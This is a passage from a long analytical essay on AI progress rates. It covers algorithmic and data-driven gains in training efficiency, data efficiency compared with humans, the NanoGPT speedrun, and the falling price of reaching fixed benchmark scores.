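Both columns are correct, but only the first shows whether the next model will have better methods than the current one. The growth in the last column comes entirely from larger training runs, so it would stop if the developer stopped increasing compute.

A forecaster who combines the 63% with the growth in compute can easily count the same improvement twice. When compute grows 3.5x in a year, the Transformer's removable loss falls by 11%, since 3.5^(−0.093) is 0.89. Measured in LSTM terms, effective compute grows 3.5 × 1.63 = 5.7x, and the LSTM's flatter scaling law gives the same 11%. But if the forecaster applies the Transformer's scaling law to the 5.7x, the predicted fall is 15%, which is four points too high.

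It is less clear how far this problem affects the 2024 estimate of about 3x a year. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the estimate is largely a by-product of the Transformer's advantage growing with scale. A reader objected that the data include many models of different sizes from after 2018, so the fitted equation should have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. But later models in those data also tended to be larger, which weakens this objection. Ho now gives considerable weight to scale dependence and says that statistical estimates like his own from 2024 tend to assume there is none.

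### How much comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text throughout, so their experiments could not measure how much improved text contributes to efficiency. In September 2026, two other researchers published an experiment that varied the text and the model recipe separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a much larger set of web pages.

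The researchers trained different combinations using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the resulting models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't compare losses, because a model predicts text better when that text resembles its training data.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x |
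| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44x | 1.88x |
| Both, as measured | about 15x | 1.57x |

Better text therefore contributed more than three times as much as better recipes. But the combined gain was only about a third of the product of the two separate gains, the same pattern as in the ablation experiments. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a text effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. That does not guarantee that the savings in compute multiply. The combined gain may fall short because the newest combination needs only a fifteenth of the compute to match the oldest, and each improvement may help less in such a small run. Some of the shortfall may also be noise, since the researchers trained most combinations only once.

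The researchers warn that the balance could differ in large models. A small model can't absorb much, so its developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one can learn from text of mixed quality. Many changes to model recipes also served purposes this experiment could not detect, such as keeping very large training runs stable. The results also depended on the tests used. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions.

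Ho thinks that data accounts for most of the progress in leading models as well. He takes the argument from another researcher, who based it on experience rather than measurements. Developers once trained mainly on unfiltered web pages, but now use heavily processed and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. This spending shows that developers expect better data to help, but not how much compute it saves.

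A team at Apple measured the gains from filtering in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), training more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. They ranked web documents by similarity to practice questions from the benchmarks and trained on the highest-ranked ones. This cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 2.1 compared with a strong public collection, and by 4.7 compared with unfiltered text. The models did best on the targeted tests but lost some of their broader abilities. When the team selected text using 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat those trained on text chosen by standard methods, so part of the benefit carried over.

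The best amount of filtering also depended on scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, models did best when trained on the top 3% of documents, while at 10²³ FLOP the predicted best share was 30%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a small sample of the web with five filtered versions of it. Their smallest models did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after many passes through it. Even adding web pages with their words in random order improved some of the larger models.

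Mohri and colleagues estimate that with about 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute, it could be best not to filter an archive of 240 trillion tokens at all. That is 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, or a little under five years of growth at 5x a year. The estimate is another long extrapolation, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Still, it suggests that the gains from filtering measured in small experiments will overstate the gains in the largest models.

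For architecture, small experiments can have the opposite bias and understate its effect. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports differences between architectures in 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Those differences were almost invisible in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. If these results hold more widely, the September experiment overstates the importance of text relative to recipes at the frontier. The same paper describes an 8-billion-parameter model that combined a modified architecture with text enriched with factual knowledge, and matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size using about a fifteenth of the training compute.

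### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes divides progress into more categories. Excluding the Transformer and its training text, he thinks improvements to the core learning method have probably raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is close to the 24% a year that the September experiment measured for model recipes. He puts methods for handling long inputs in a separate category because he has no good estimate of their effect. He also separates techniques that make a model more useful, such as training on human feedback, because he doubts that a saving in compute describes them well.

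He also separates out optimisation for particular hardware, such as dividing the work better among thousands of chips. This can save a lot of money, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot run faster than its peak speed. Much of the work only prevents losses. If a developer buys more chips, the share of peak speed it achieves may fall from 60% to 40%, and engineers who restore it to 60% may record a 1.5x improvement. The growth in compute already includes that improvement, so a forecaster should not count it again. Figures that a reader collected for large training runs between 2019 and 2025 support this view, with developers achieving between 30% and 55% of peak speed and little sign of a trend.

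Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests the reduction could be the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data.

Only the total is measured, and he chose the factors to show that his account is plausible. But the example gives an upper limit for a small model. Without the gain from hardware, the reduction is 100-fold, or 1.9x a year. If we also exclude optimisation, which lowers cost without reducing the number of FLOP, the reduction is 40-fold, or 1.7x a year. That is only slightly above the 1.57x in the September experiment and well below most estimates based on larger models.

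### Distillation and synthetic data

Neither the September experiment nor the LSTM comparison includes distillation, which can greatly reduce training compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the earlier language model it was distilled from, and took only 3% as much compute to train. This is a gain of more than 30x, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

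Leaving out the teacher's compute is most misleading when few models learn from the same teacher. If training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training each student takes 3, a developer who needs only one student uses 103 units in total and saves nothing. With ten students the average is 13 units per student, a saving of nearly 8x. If the developer would have trained the teacher anyway, the full saving of 33x is real.

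Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, can work in a similar way. A model may rewrite web pages more clearly, produce exercises, or generate worked solutions for a smaller model to copy. This makes data and algorithms harder to separate. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, so its data came entirely from its algorithm. Dividing that system's progress between the two would make little sense.

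The same reader argued that distillation should improve efficiency only once. After every developer has adopted it, small models should advance at the same pace as the large models they learn from. Byrnes replied that this would still keep costs falling at a fixed level of ability, because a better teacher lets a developer reach that level with a smaller student. His reply is convincing for models that are catching up, but the gains depend on someone continuing to train better teachers.

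### Whether the gains add up

These explanations apply to different estimates. The 2024 study measured how well models predict a fixed text, which better training data improve only slightly, so scale dependence is the more relevant explanation for its 22,000x estimate. The reconstruction comes within a factor of 6.5 of that figure, and mixture-of-experts might account for much of the remaining gap. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, two later papers report gains from mixture-of-experts of 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP respectively, and both found that the gain grows with compute. Replacing the assumed 2x with 7x would raise the reconstruction from 3,360x to about 11,800x, although some of the later designs did not exist in 2023.

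The numbers for text prediction are therefore compatible, but this is a weak test because a range as wide as 485x to 35,860x would have agreed with almost any published estimate.

The faster estimates, such as Scher's 16x a year and Ho's best guess of 10x, rely mainly on benchmark scores, which data, distillation and post-training all affect. In a rough calculation over five years, better text and recipes give 9.5x, at 1.57x a year. Ho's figure of roughly 10x for early reasoning models brings the total to 95x, or 2.5x a year. Adding the full 33x from distillation gives about 3,100x, or 5x a year, which is short of the 100,000x needed for 10x a year.

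This calculation tends to overstate the total gain, because gains usually combine to less than their product, but it may also understate it, because the 1.57x comes from very small models. The result makes gains of several times a year plausible but doesn't explain 10x a year. Ho also isn't fully convinced that the numbers add up, because some estimates still show very fast progress after attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

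Part of the remainder may reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examined how smaller models came to reach a fixed score on a knowledge test, and attributed about half of the efficiency improvement to methods specific to individual developers and half to progress they all shared. Differences between developers can be large. A reader of Byrnes's essay noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepMind may have had better methods, but it also had about twenty times as much text from books.

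### What would keep the gains coming

Improvements to the basic model recipe do not depend on ever larger training runs, but at 24% to 30% a year, they are slower than the 41% annual growth in transistor counts under Moore's law.

The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs will keep growing only as long as training compute does, and a forecast based on the Transformer's own scaling law already includes this growth. Further progress of this kind would require a new method that improves faster with compute than today's methods do. Gundlach and colleagues found only two strongly scale-dependent changes in eleven years, too few to predict when the next will come.

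Forethought argues that larger training runs make methods like the Transformer easier to discover. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, but a researcher running a small experiment might have missed the difference. Training with more compute than anyone has yet used might also reveal unprecedented improvements. If so, past rates of progress are a poor guide, because methods could stagnate while compute stays level or improve suddenly after it grows.

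Gains from data depend less on the size of the training run. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale dependence does. But filtering only selects from existing text, and it becomes less valuable as models grow. Developers can keep paying experts to write new material, or use models to generate it, for as long as the results justify the cost. The largest gains will then probably be in the tasks developers choose to pay for, so a trend measured on those tasks may be a poor guide to progress on others.

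## Learning from less data and in less time

Most of the efficiency gains described so far are savings in computation, so data efficiency and training time have to be measured separately. Both have improved, but the records are much shorter and patchier than those for chips.

### Less computation, more text

Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer can save computation by training a smaller model on more text, as long as the parameters fall by a larger factor than the tokens rise. Switching from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's saved computation in this way. The two models below reach the same loss according to DeepMind's formula.

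| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 3.2 billion | 180 billion | 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The second model needs 3.7 times less computation but 4.2 times more text. This counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency in the usual statistics, although data efficiency got worse.

Chinchilla's rule gives about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that developers now use as many as 2,000. Reaching the same loss this way takes more training compute than Chinchilla's proportions would, but the model is smaller and so takes less compute to run.

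### Game-playing systems

In games, researchers can measure data efficiency by counting how many steps a system plays before it reaches a given score. In 2021 Florian Dorner compared published training curves and found that data efficiency on Atari video games had doubled every 10 to 18 months. On simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, the doubling time ranged from 4 to 24 months, depending on the task and the target.

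Later that year a system called EfficientZero came close to the Atari scores of DQN, DeepMind's system from 2015, with a 500th of the data. It had about two hours of play, compared with 38 days for DQN. Data efficiency had therefore doubled nine times in under seven years, or about once every nine months. But EfficientZero built an internal model of each game and used it to plan ahead, so part of this gain came from doing far more computation for each step of play.

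### Learning more from a fixed text

Language-model developers had less reason to use data efficiently while they could keep collecting fresh text. Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested how much a model could learn from only 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation.

Training on the same text many times and making the model larger help only up to a point. Past that point the model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay helped. This setting discourages memorisation by pulling the parameters towards zero, and the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Averaging the predictions of a group of separately trained models, called an ensemble, also helped.

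| Recipe | Best loss | Data efficiency at the predicted limit | Data efficiency as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text, best model size | 3.75 (measured) | 1x | 1x |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 (predicted limit) | 2.29x | 2.09x |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (predicted limit) | 5.17x | 3.75x |

The predicted limits are the losses that the fitted curves approach as the models become infinitely large. In the last row, the ensembles also become infinitely large. To convert loss into data efficiency, the researchers trained models with the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated how much text that recipe would need to match each result.

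The measured 3.75x gain came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each was trained on the text 16 times, as the group's usual ensemble settings imply, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same computation would train one model with a billion parameters on 22 billion different tokens, 110 times as much text. The method is therefore useful only where text is scarce. The fitted curves suggest that the fivefold gain would persist with more text, but leading models are trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text as the largest collection in these experiments.

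Kim and colleagues also trained an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model kept its original training settings. Smaller batches alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and they might have helped the single model too.

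Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports an even larger gain in data efficiency, of tenfold. The Slowrun is an open contest to reach the lowest loss by training on 100 million tokens, with no limit on computation. Within a few weeks, an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in all, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

A tenfold gain in a few weeks is weak evidence about future progress, because few people had recently worked on the problem and the main remedies were old. Kim and colleagues point out that the best models on the Penn Treebank had already used ensembles and strong regularisation, a family of methods that includes weight decay. The two results also do not form a trend, since they use different amounts of text and different baselines. Longer statistical series are no more helpful. Ho and colleagues' fitted equation implied that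 data efficiency in language models grew 2.5x a year, while Whitfill's alternative exponent reduced this to 10% a year.

### Patel's comparison with people

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the essay *The sample efficiency black hole* (also titled *The data black hole at the center of AI*). He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is at least 50,000 times as many as a person takes in, and more than a million times as many for a model trained on over 200 trillion.

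Other skills show a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world count as training.

He also doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example, and thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the training data. They pay hundreds of experts to demonstrate each new skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice. The September 2026 experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, in which better text helped more than better model recipes, is consistent with this view. But it measured savings in computation, so it does not settle how data efficiency has changed.

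The gap may exist because models are still too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, but DeepMind's formula limits how much data this can save. The earlier Chinchilla example with 370 billion tokens has a removable loss of 0.43, partly from its size and partly from its limited text. An infinitely large model would have no loss from its size, so it would reach the same 0.43 with about 43 billion tokens. That is a saving of 8.5x, close to the factor of 10 that Patel gives.

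The formula describes ordinary training, and methods like those of Kim and colleagues can do better. But even if their full 5.17x gain multiplied with the 8.5x gain, the 44x total would still leave people more than 1,000 times as data-efficient as models that read 10 trillion tokens.

### What counts as human data

Some critics say that evolution began each person's training long before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, though its three billion letters at two bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution could instead have produced a better way of learning. In that case the gap between people and models is real, but researchers could in principle discover a similar method. Patel adds that evolution cannot explain why a pre-trained model needs so many more examples than an educated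 adult to learn one more skill.

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Counting this input would raise their total to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens, by Patel's estimate, and would shrink the gap to a factor of very roughly 1,000. He objects to counting it because blind and deaf people miss much of it but are just as intelligent in general. Gwern makes the same argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. But both groups still learn through their other senses, so the argument shows only that people can do without one large source of data, and they might not do as well without all of them.

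Children can also choose what to learn, by exploring and asking questions, while a model in pre-training reads whatever its developers provide. Gwern notes that choosing examples well could in theory account for the entire gap, but he thinks the things children choose to look at are not especially informative.

The choice of test may matter more. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so it is unfair to compare how much text each needs to reach a given loss. Models also absorb far more facts than any person knows, and learning those facts takes some of the trillions of tokens they train on.

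A fairer test would measure how much text a model needs to reach human level in one ability. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, comes closer to this. It limits training data to 100 million words, about as many as a child hears, and tests the models on grammar and understanding. The organisers reported that the first winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words, which suggests that most of that text was unnecessary, at least for these abilities.

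### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can also learn from examples in a user's prompt, without any change to its parameters. In crescit_eundo's 2026 discussion thread on Patel's essay, one commenter argued that this is the fair comparison for an adult learning something new. A model can pick up a pattern from a few examples or even one, and the commenter said this also works for new programming languages. The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's figure for pre-training but says it is "measuring the wrong loop".

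This is a good reply to the claim that models always need enormous numbers of examples. However, what a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it and supplies it again. The commenter also conceded that models use prompts less reliably as they get longer. If prompts were enough, developers would have little reason to spend billions of dollars a year on expert demonstrations and practice tasks. Trends in training compute also don't measure learning within a prompt.

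### Whether the gap matters

Patel himself thinks AI can be useful despite poor data efficiency. A developer trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can pay for itself. This works best for common tasks, which developers can cover in training, and less well for jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, among which he counts software engineering.

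Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site compared the preoccupation with data efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of your strengths. Current methods are already producing valuable systems, and nobody can predict when a breakthrough in learning will come. This is reasonable advice for a company, but a forecaster still has to judge which tasks current methods can handle.

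Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects AI systems to remain much less data-efficient than people even when they first match human researchers at AI research. Those systems might then find a better learning method. Forethought argues that such a method would probably work on many kinds of task, even if AI systems developed it entirely on computers. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. One of Patel's readers called such a plan circular because it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. It isn't strictly circular, since researchers routinely build systems that do things the researchers cannot. But past trends in data efficiency cannot show when, or whether, AI systems would find such a method.

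### Training time and the number of chips

The time a training run takes is

time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains).

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips about 58 days if each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second. Adding chips also shortens a run, so shorter training times are evidence of better methods only if the hardware stays the same.

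MLPerf Training is a set of speed tests from the industry body MLCommons. Companies report how long they take to train a model to a specified quality. The hardware can vary, but in the main division every company must use the same specified model, so the results mostly reflect the chips and the software that runs them. In November 2023 MLCommons reported that the best results had become up to 49 times faster in five years, compared with the 5.7 times that Moore's law would give.

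Much of this came from using more chips. In June 2023 NVIDIA reported finishing a test based on GPT-3 in 10.9 minutes with 3,584 of its H100 chips. Five months later it reported 3.9 minutes with 10,752 chips. Training was 2.8 times as fast with three times as many chips, so the total chip time rose slightly. MLCommons also replaces its tests as models age, and in 2025 it retired the GPT-3 test in favour of one based on a newer model. The results are useful to buyers of large computer systems, but they are a poor measure of progress in learning.

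### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of methods because everyone uses the same hardware, eight H100 chips. Contestants train a small language model until its loss on a public collection of web text falls to 3.28. The starting point was a 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup (METR, 2026). Wang (2026) reported a further record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

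Speed doubled about every five months on average over these two years, but the pace varied a great deal. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the times for 2025.

| Period | Training time | Doubling time in speed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 3 minutes | 2 months |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes throughout | little progress |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 3 minutes to 77 seconds | 9 months |

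The early progress was fast because the contest started from an old recipe. METR classified the records and found that ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries had made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas that originated in the speedrun 1.6 times, for a combined speedup of about 32 times. The classification involved judgement and some help from an AI model, but new ideas clearly contributed much less than existing ones. The 1.6x speedup from new ideas over 22 months is about 29% a year, close to the 24% to 30% a year that other estimates gave for improvements to the basic model recipe.

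In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach spreads the whole gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. This gives an efficiency gain of 1.61x a year, or a doubling time of about 17 months.

He also estimated the FLOP used by each record holder and found that almost all the speedup came from doing less computation. Better use of the chips, for example through shorter number formats, contributed only about 1.1x, but the 45-minute baseline already ran on well-optimised software. The cost of training a larger version of GPT-2 fell from $43,000–50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about 10x of this to cheaper hardware, 3x to using fewer FLOP and a little over 2x to better use of the chips, though he warns that the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four.

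The speedrun is also indirect evidence about data efficiency. The rules roughly fix the number of parameters the model uses for each token, so contestants can cut computation substantially only by training on fewer tokens. Most of the 31-fold gain must therefore be in data efficiency, at least for this small model and this dataset. That counts against Patel's suspicion that models have hardly improved at learning from each example, though much of the gain may come from fixing wasteful settings in the old training recipe.

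### From small records to large models

Some speedrun inventions have worked at a much larger scale. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the speedrun, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Gundlach found that the combined improvements helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as one with 124 million. In a parallel contest for a 350-million-parameter model, most of the progress came in a single step, when contestants applied what had worked on the smaller model.

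But 1.5 billion parameters is tiny compared with leading models. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks will probably not scale. Contestants also tune their settings to one loss target on one collection of text. The speedrun misses some gains too, because a method that helps only in very large runs would never set a record. Gundlach found no innovation in the speedrun whose benefit depends on scale as strongly as that of switching from LSTMs to Transformers. The 1.61x a year therefore measures progress on small models, and the rate for large ones could be higher or lower.

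Small contests can also start from recipes that nobody has tried hard to improve. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contestants train a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. They cut its training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup, while using 22 times fewer artificial datasets. Gains this large probably reflect the starting point more than the pace of research.

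### A counterpart to Moore's law

The best argument for treating the speedrun as a lawlike trend is METR's (2026) finding that the average proportional gain per contribution had stayed about the same since January 2025. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes around 16 hours of work, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work for one person.

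If each gain takes the same amount of effort, the doubling time depends on how much effort people put in. That effort can change quickly, especially now that AI agents take part. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which they could change the optimiser and training settings but not the model or the data. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the better agent had cut the number of training steps to 2,930, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

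Neither data efficiency nor training time yet has a historical record comparable to the one behind Moore's law. The game results cover only a few years and one kind of task, and the work on fixed text consists of separate experiments. MLPerf has run since 2018, but its times combine the effects of better chips and more chips. The speedrun is the cleanest series, but it covers only two years, and extrapolating from it would have produced a large error. In January 2025, extending the trend of the previous eight months would have given a training time of under two seconds by March 2026, when the actual record was 86 seconds.

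## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

People most often use the phrase "a Moore's law for AI" to describe the falling price of using AI. They pick a benchmark score and track the price of running the cheapest model that reaches it. This price has fallen much faster than the price of chips, but it measures only inference, the running of a finished model, and not how cheaply or quickly a model learns.

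Developers sell inference by the token, so

cost per task = price per token × tokens used.

The second factor matters because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, which comes to one cent. A newer model costs $1 per million but uses 20,000 tokens, which comes to two cents. If the old model gets 30% of the questions right and the new one 90%, a correct answer costs an average of 3.3 cents from the old model and 2.2 cents from the new. The price has therefore fallen by 90% per token, doubled per question, and fallen by a third per correct answer.

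### Epoch AI's comparison with older technologies

In September 2026 Epoch AI announced that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology, with prices falling by a factor of 13 a year. The figure comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they used five benchmarks with data from 2023 onwards. Two test mathematics, two consist of chess and other game puzzles, and the fifth, GPQA Diamond, has multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. For each score, Emberson and Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting all the tokens it used. The cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, which compounds to a factor of about 13 a year (1 / 0.53⁴).

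| Technology | Years | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13x | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 4.7 years |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 14 years |

The comparison uses about three years of prices for AI and decades of prices for the other series. AI prices can't fall 13x a year for as long as the others fell, since 24 years at that rate would make AI about 10²⁷ times cheaper. Emberson and Roodman also acknowledge that the older series mostly track the market price of a fairly uniform product, while theirs covers many changing services.

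The cost of solving a particular problem would be a closer match from computing, because it falls with better algorithms as well as better machines. For example, their combined speedup on Bixby's linear programs works out at 2.6x a year. This measures speed rather than price, but it suggests that a fairer comparison would narrow the gap without closing it.

Press reports mostly repeated a more dramatic example. OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond (corrected for guessing, equivalent to 81.25% of answers right) for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. At 13x a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

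The rate also varies between benchmarks. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter (7x to 9x a year) on the game puzzles and by 50% to 52% a quarter (16x to 19x a year) on mathematics. Some of this may reflect developers training their models for popular tests. Randomised elements make it harder to prepare a model for a test's questions, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell faster on the tests without them.

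The price of a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the price drops by 66% a quarter at first (about 75x a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (about 5x a year). These figures compare newly reached scores with older ones, not earlier years with later ones, so they don't support the suggestion in Tom's Hardware that progress may be slowing.

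Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a given level of performance can charge extra until others catch up, though they did not test this. For example, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of the cost per task.

Prices can also fall suddenly without a new model. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% in one day, a fivefold fall, and attributed the cut to running its models more efficiently (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

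### Separating algorithms from competition and hardware

Earlier estimates tracked the price per token. In Epoch AI's older data, the cheapest model scoring at least 87% on the knowledge test MMLU cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023 and $0.18 in February 2025, an 83-fold fall in 15 months. Such comparisons overstate the saving if the newer model uses more tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. They took token counts from Epoch AI and prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the equation

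log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The coefficient β₂ shows how the price changes over time for models with the same score. If it is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main fit leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with open-weight models only. Anyone can download and run these, so companies that host them compete on price and cannot charge much more than the computation costs. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware.

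| Models and adjustment | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x (2.4x–11.5x) | 11.7x (5.3x–25.9x) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6x (2.2x–9.6x) | 4.7x (1.9x–11.3x) |
| Open-weight, after removing hardware gains | 3.2x (1.5x–6.8x) | 3.3x (1.4x–7.9x) |

The brackets give 90% intervals. On a third benchmark, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the estimate for all models was 4.7x, but its interval runs from 0.7x to 32x and so includes the possibility of no progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the total decline at 5x to 10x a year and attribute about 3x to algorithms.

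The hardware adjustment is slightly too large. It divides by 1.43, which would be right if the cost of computation fell by 30% a year, but the cited source reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead leaves about 3.5x.

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that an earlier model beat on both price and score, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2x a year, less than better hardware alone should have produced. They suggest that developers of the beaten models had other goals, such as speed. The 3x rate therefore describes the open models with the lowest price for their score, rather than open models in general.

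This 3x matches Ho and colleagues' rounded estimate for training efficiency, but the two figures measure different things. Here, "algorithms" means anything other than competition and hardware that lowers the price of getting a given score from a finished model, including distillation and better data.

### The rising cost of running the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best-performing model of the day on these benchmarks became 3x to 18x more expensive each year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed score falls. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The 3x to 18x range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

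Some progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast. The difference was smaller in mathematics and programming.

An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found less dependence on cost. The length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubled about every three months even after Redwood excluded models that cost too much to run. But models may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make their typical costs look too low.

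Epoch AI has argued that high running costs may also be temporary, because the cost of a given capability falls so quickly. It was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had emphasised that users pay for inference every time they use a model, while a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI's argument is reasonable for people who are satisfied with last year's capabilities, but those who always want the newest may see their costs keep rising.

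### Zhu's index of the whole market

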